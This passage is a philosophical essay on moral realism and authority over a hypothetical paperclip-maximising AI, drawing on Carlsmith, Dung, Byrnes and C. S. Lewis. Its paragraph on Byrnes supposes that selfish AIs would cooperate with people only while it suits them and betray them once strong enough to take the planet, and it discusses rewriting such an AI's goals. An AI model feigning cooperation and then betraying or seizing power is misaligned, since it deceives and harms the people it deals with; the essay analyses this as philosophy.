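Carlsmith tests whether realism would supply the missing authority by supposing that it is true and that pleasure is the one true value. If you want to maximise pleasure, you are then right and Clippy is wrong, though you were only lucky to have been born with the right values. Being right does not entitle you to *demand* that Clippy maximise pleasure. You could tell Clippy, or the men in the alley, that they are failing to pursue what is truly worth pursuing, but that would still be counsel, no different in kind from telling the men that they would disapprove of themselves on reflection.

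Carlsmith concludes that being objectively right doesn't by itself give someone moral authority, although he thinks it would help. This matters for the argument about unanimity. The hope behind "bad, full stop" was that Clippy would be mistaken in wanting the paperclips, but even if it were, that alone wouldn't explain why it must take orders from us.

A superintelligent machine that knew the moral truth also might not care about it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung considers the view that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without feeling some motivation to do it. He reports that about 41% of metaethics specialists in the 2020 PhilPapers survey lean towards this view, and 65% towards realism. If the view is right, it seems that a machine that knew the moral truth would have to be moved by it. But the view is about what counts as a sincere moral judgment.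 If a machine says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips, the view implies only that the machine didn't really judge killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting."

Carlsmith suggests that some of the authority comes from norms of cooperation. Agents who care about things as different as paperclips and pleasure all have strong reasons to commit to rules that prevent needless conflict and leave each of them room to pursue their own ends. Perhaps these are the rules they would choose if they didn't know which agent they would be. When Carlsmith tells the men in the alley to stop, he is speaking for those rules as well as for the men's victim. He is also showing the men a kind of respect, because he treats them as members of a community who have broken its norms, rather than as a natural hazard like an avalanche.

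These norms would give us a good case against a machine that killed people for their atoms. But on the empty planet they seem to count against both sides, because you and Clippy are equally unwilling to compromise. The cooperative solution is presumably to divide the planet, and Clippy could then fill its half with paperclips without breaking any rule. So if authority comes from cooperation, it covers what agents do to one another, but not whether a universe of paperclips is worse than a flourishing one.

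An agent can also follow such norms without recognising any authority in them. In *Response to nostalgebraist*, Steven Byrnes points out that companies cooperate all the time without caring about one another's profits, by using contracts, collateral and audited accounts and by checking each other's reputations. He expects selfish AIs to cooperate with people in the same way for as long as it suits the AIs, and to betray people as soon as it doesn't. An agent strong enough to take the whole planet has much less reason to sign a contract for half of it. Anyone who replies that the agent would have agreed to the rules before it knew how strong it would be still has to explain why that should matter to it now.

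Carlsmith admits that his account fails to capture how he reacts to the men in the alley. It feels to him as if "God roars in anger" when they kick the man. He thinks non-naturalist realism is probably false, but he imagines someone much wiser telling him that it is true and asking whether part of him had known it all along.

### The soldier and his flag

Some people find it absurd for an anti-realist to fight for the planet. The blogger nostalgebraist, whom Byrnes quotes at length, compares people who fear paperclip machines to a man who says he would be waving a different flag if he had been born in another country, but who enlists and kills for the flag he happens to have. He can't argue with the enemy, because there is no argument in his favour. Nor can he show them the value of what he is defending, because its value isn't there to be seen. It is the most important thing in the world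 to him, for no reason, and he wishes he could give it up.

Byrnes accepts most of this. He says moral anti-realism is true, however silly it can be made to sound. If he had been born a sadistic sociopath, he would value pain and suffering. He wasn't, so he opposes them, and he will keep opposing them and invite others to join him. He rejects only the ending, asking why he would want to give up the things he cares about most.

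Byrnes seems right about that. The soldier's story is sad because he secretly finds his flag pointless, but people don't find their children or friends pointless. Many of our attachments would be different if our lives had gone differently. A woman might now love a different husband if she had met someone else at twenty, and knowing this needn't weaken her love for the one she has.

The claim that the soldier has no reasons is also too quick. He can say what he loves about his country, just as we can say what a universe of paperclips would lack. What he can't do is give reasons that would persuade someone who cares about none of those things. Byrnes offers a grim illustration. People sometimes try to persuade sociopaths to be kind because it is right, and the sociopaths learn only how to manipulate others more skilfully. (He thinks he read this in a popular book and isn't completely sure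 of it.)

A realist soldier could think that the enemy was mistaken, which might comfort him, but he would have no more success than an anti-realist in persuading an enemy who couldn't see the value of what he was defending. An anti-realist can also hold up the jewel. Kirwin describes a friend who helps you appreciate a late Beethoven quartet by choosing it with your interests in mind and pointing out the passages that move him. She thinks this teaches you to see value that was already there, while an anti-realist will say that the friend has drawn out a response you were capable of having. On either account, the method works on Fred but not on Clippy.

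### C. S. Lewis's charge of tyranny

If argument can't change Clippy's values, we might consider changing them by other means. C. S. Lewis feared that people who don't believe in objective value would come to treat one another this way. Carlsmith examines this fear through Lewis's book *The Abolition of Man*.

Lewis thought that cultures everywhere have recognised an objective moral law, which he called the Tao. In his example, a Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country, and teaches his son to believe it, passes on a standard that binds them both, like an old bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who teaches this only because he finds the belief useful is more like a poultry-keeper, who shapes birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis imagined a generation of "conditioners" who could fix the values of everyone after them but had no belief in the Tao to guide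 them. He concluded that without objective value there can't be "a rule which is not tyranny or an obedience which is not slavery".

The drug in the water supply would be conditioning in this sense. But Lewis's charge also applies to an anti-realist who brings up children to care about the future of humanity. She can't claim to be helping them see an independent truth, so she seems to be just making them want what she wants.

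Carlsmith replies that even if anti-realism did imply that we are all tyrants, this wouldn't be evidence against it. Believing in the Tao regardless wouldn't help either. If the belief were false, a ruler who held it would be a tyrant with a false sense of legitimacy, which would make his tyranny harder to notice and correct.

Carlsmith also denies the implication. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips. You divert it towards another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and is very glad to exist. You have decided what sort of values will come into the world, but you haven't broken into anyone's house and altered her brain. Bob isn't your slave either, since he acts on his own motives after thinking for as long as he likes. You could predict his choices, but Carlsmith sees no reason why that should make Bob less free than someone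 whose character came from chance.

Children are a harder case because they already exist but don't yet have settled values that a parent could consult. A mother who teaches her son to share might wonder whether, deep down, he is an admirer of Ayn Rand who would despise the lesson. Carlsmith suspects there may be no answer. Other people partly shape a child's values and, to some extent, an adult's. Friends, lovers, artists and teachers all change what people care about, and not always by appealing to what those people cared about before.

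Carlsmith thinks anti-realists can still distinguish better and worse ways of influencing people's moral views. It matters whether people consent, whether they understand what they are getting into, and whether they can leave. The method matters too: he is happy for someone to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. He concedes that an anti-realist can't prefer argument on the grounds that it leads to an independent truth, and that realism, if true, could offer kinds of authority that are hard to find elsewhere. But realists also need rules about methods, because even if there were a true list of values, it wouldn't be acceptable to hold people down and rewrite their brains until they believed in it.

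Carlsmith would allow an exception in an emergency. If a Nazi is about to kill five children and the only way to stop him is a dart that will make him permanently kind, it is permissible to fire the dart. What he is about to do justifies this, and a difference in values alone would not. We should think very differently about firing the dart at a law-abiding woman who loves paperclips and stacks boxes of them in her backyard. By the same standard, people may stop Clippy from melting down an inhabited planet, and may even rewrite its goals if nothing gentler will work. They have no such justification if Clippy only wants a few lifeless moons that nobody else has any use for, however ugly they find the result.
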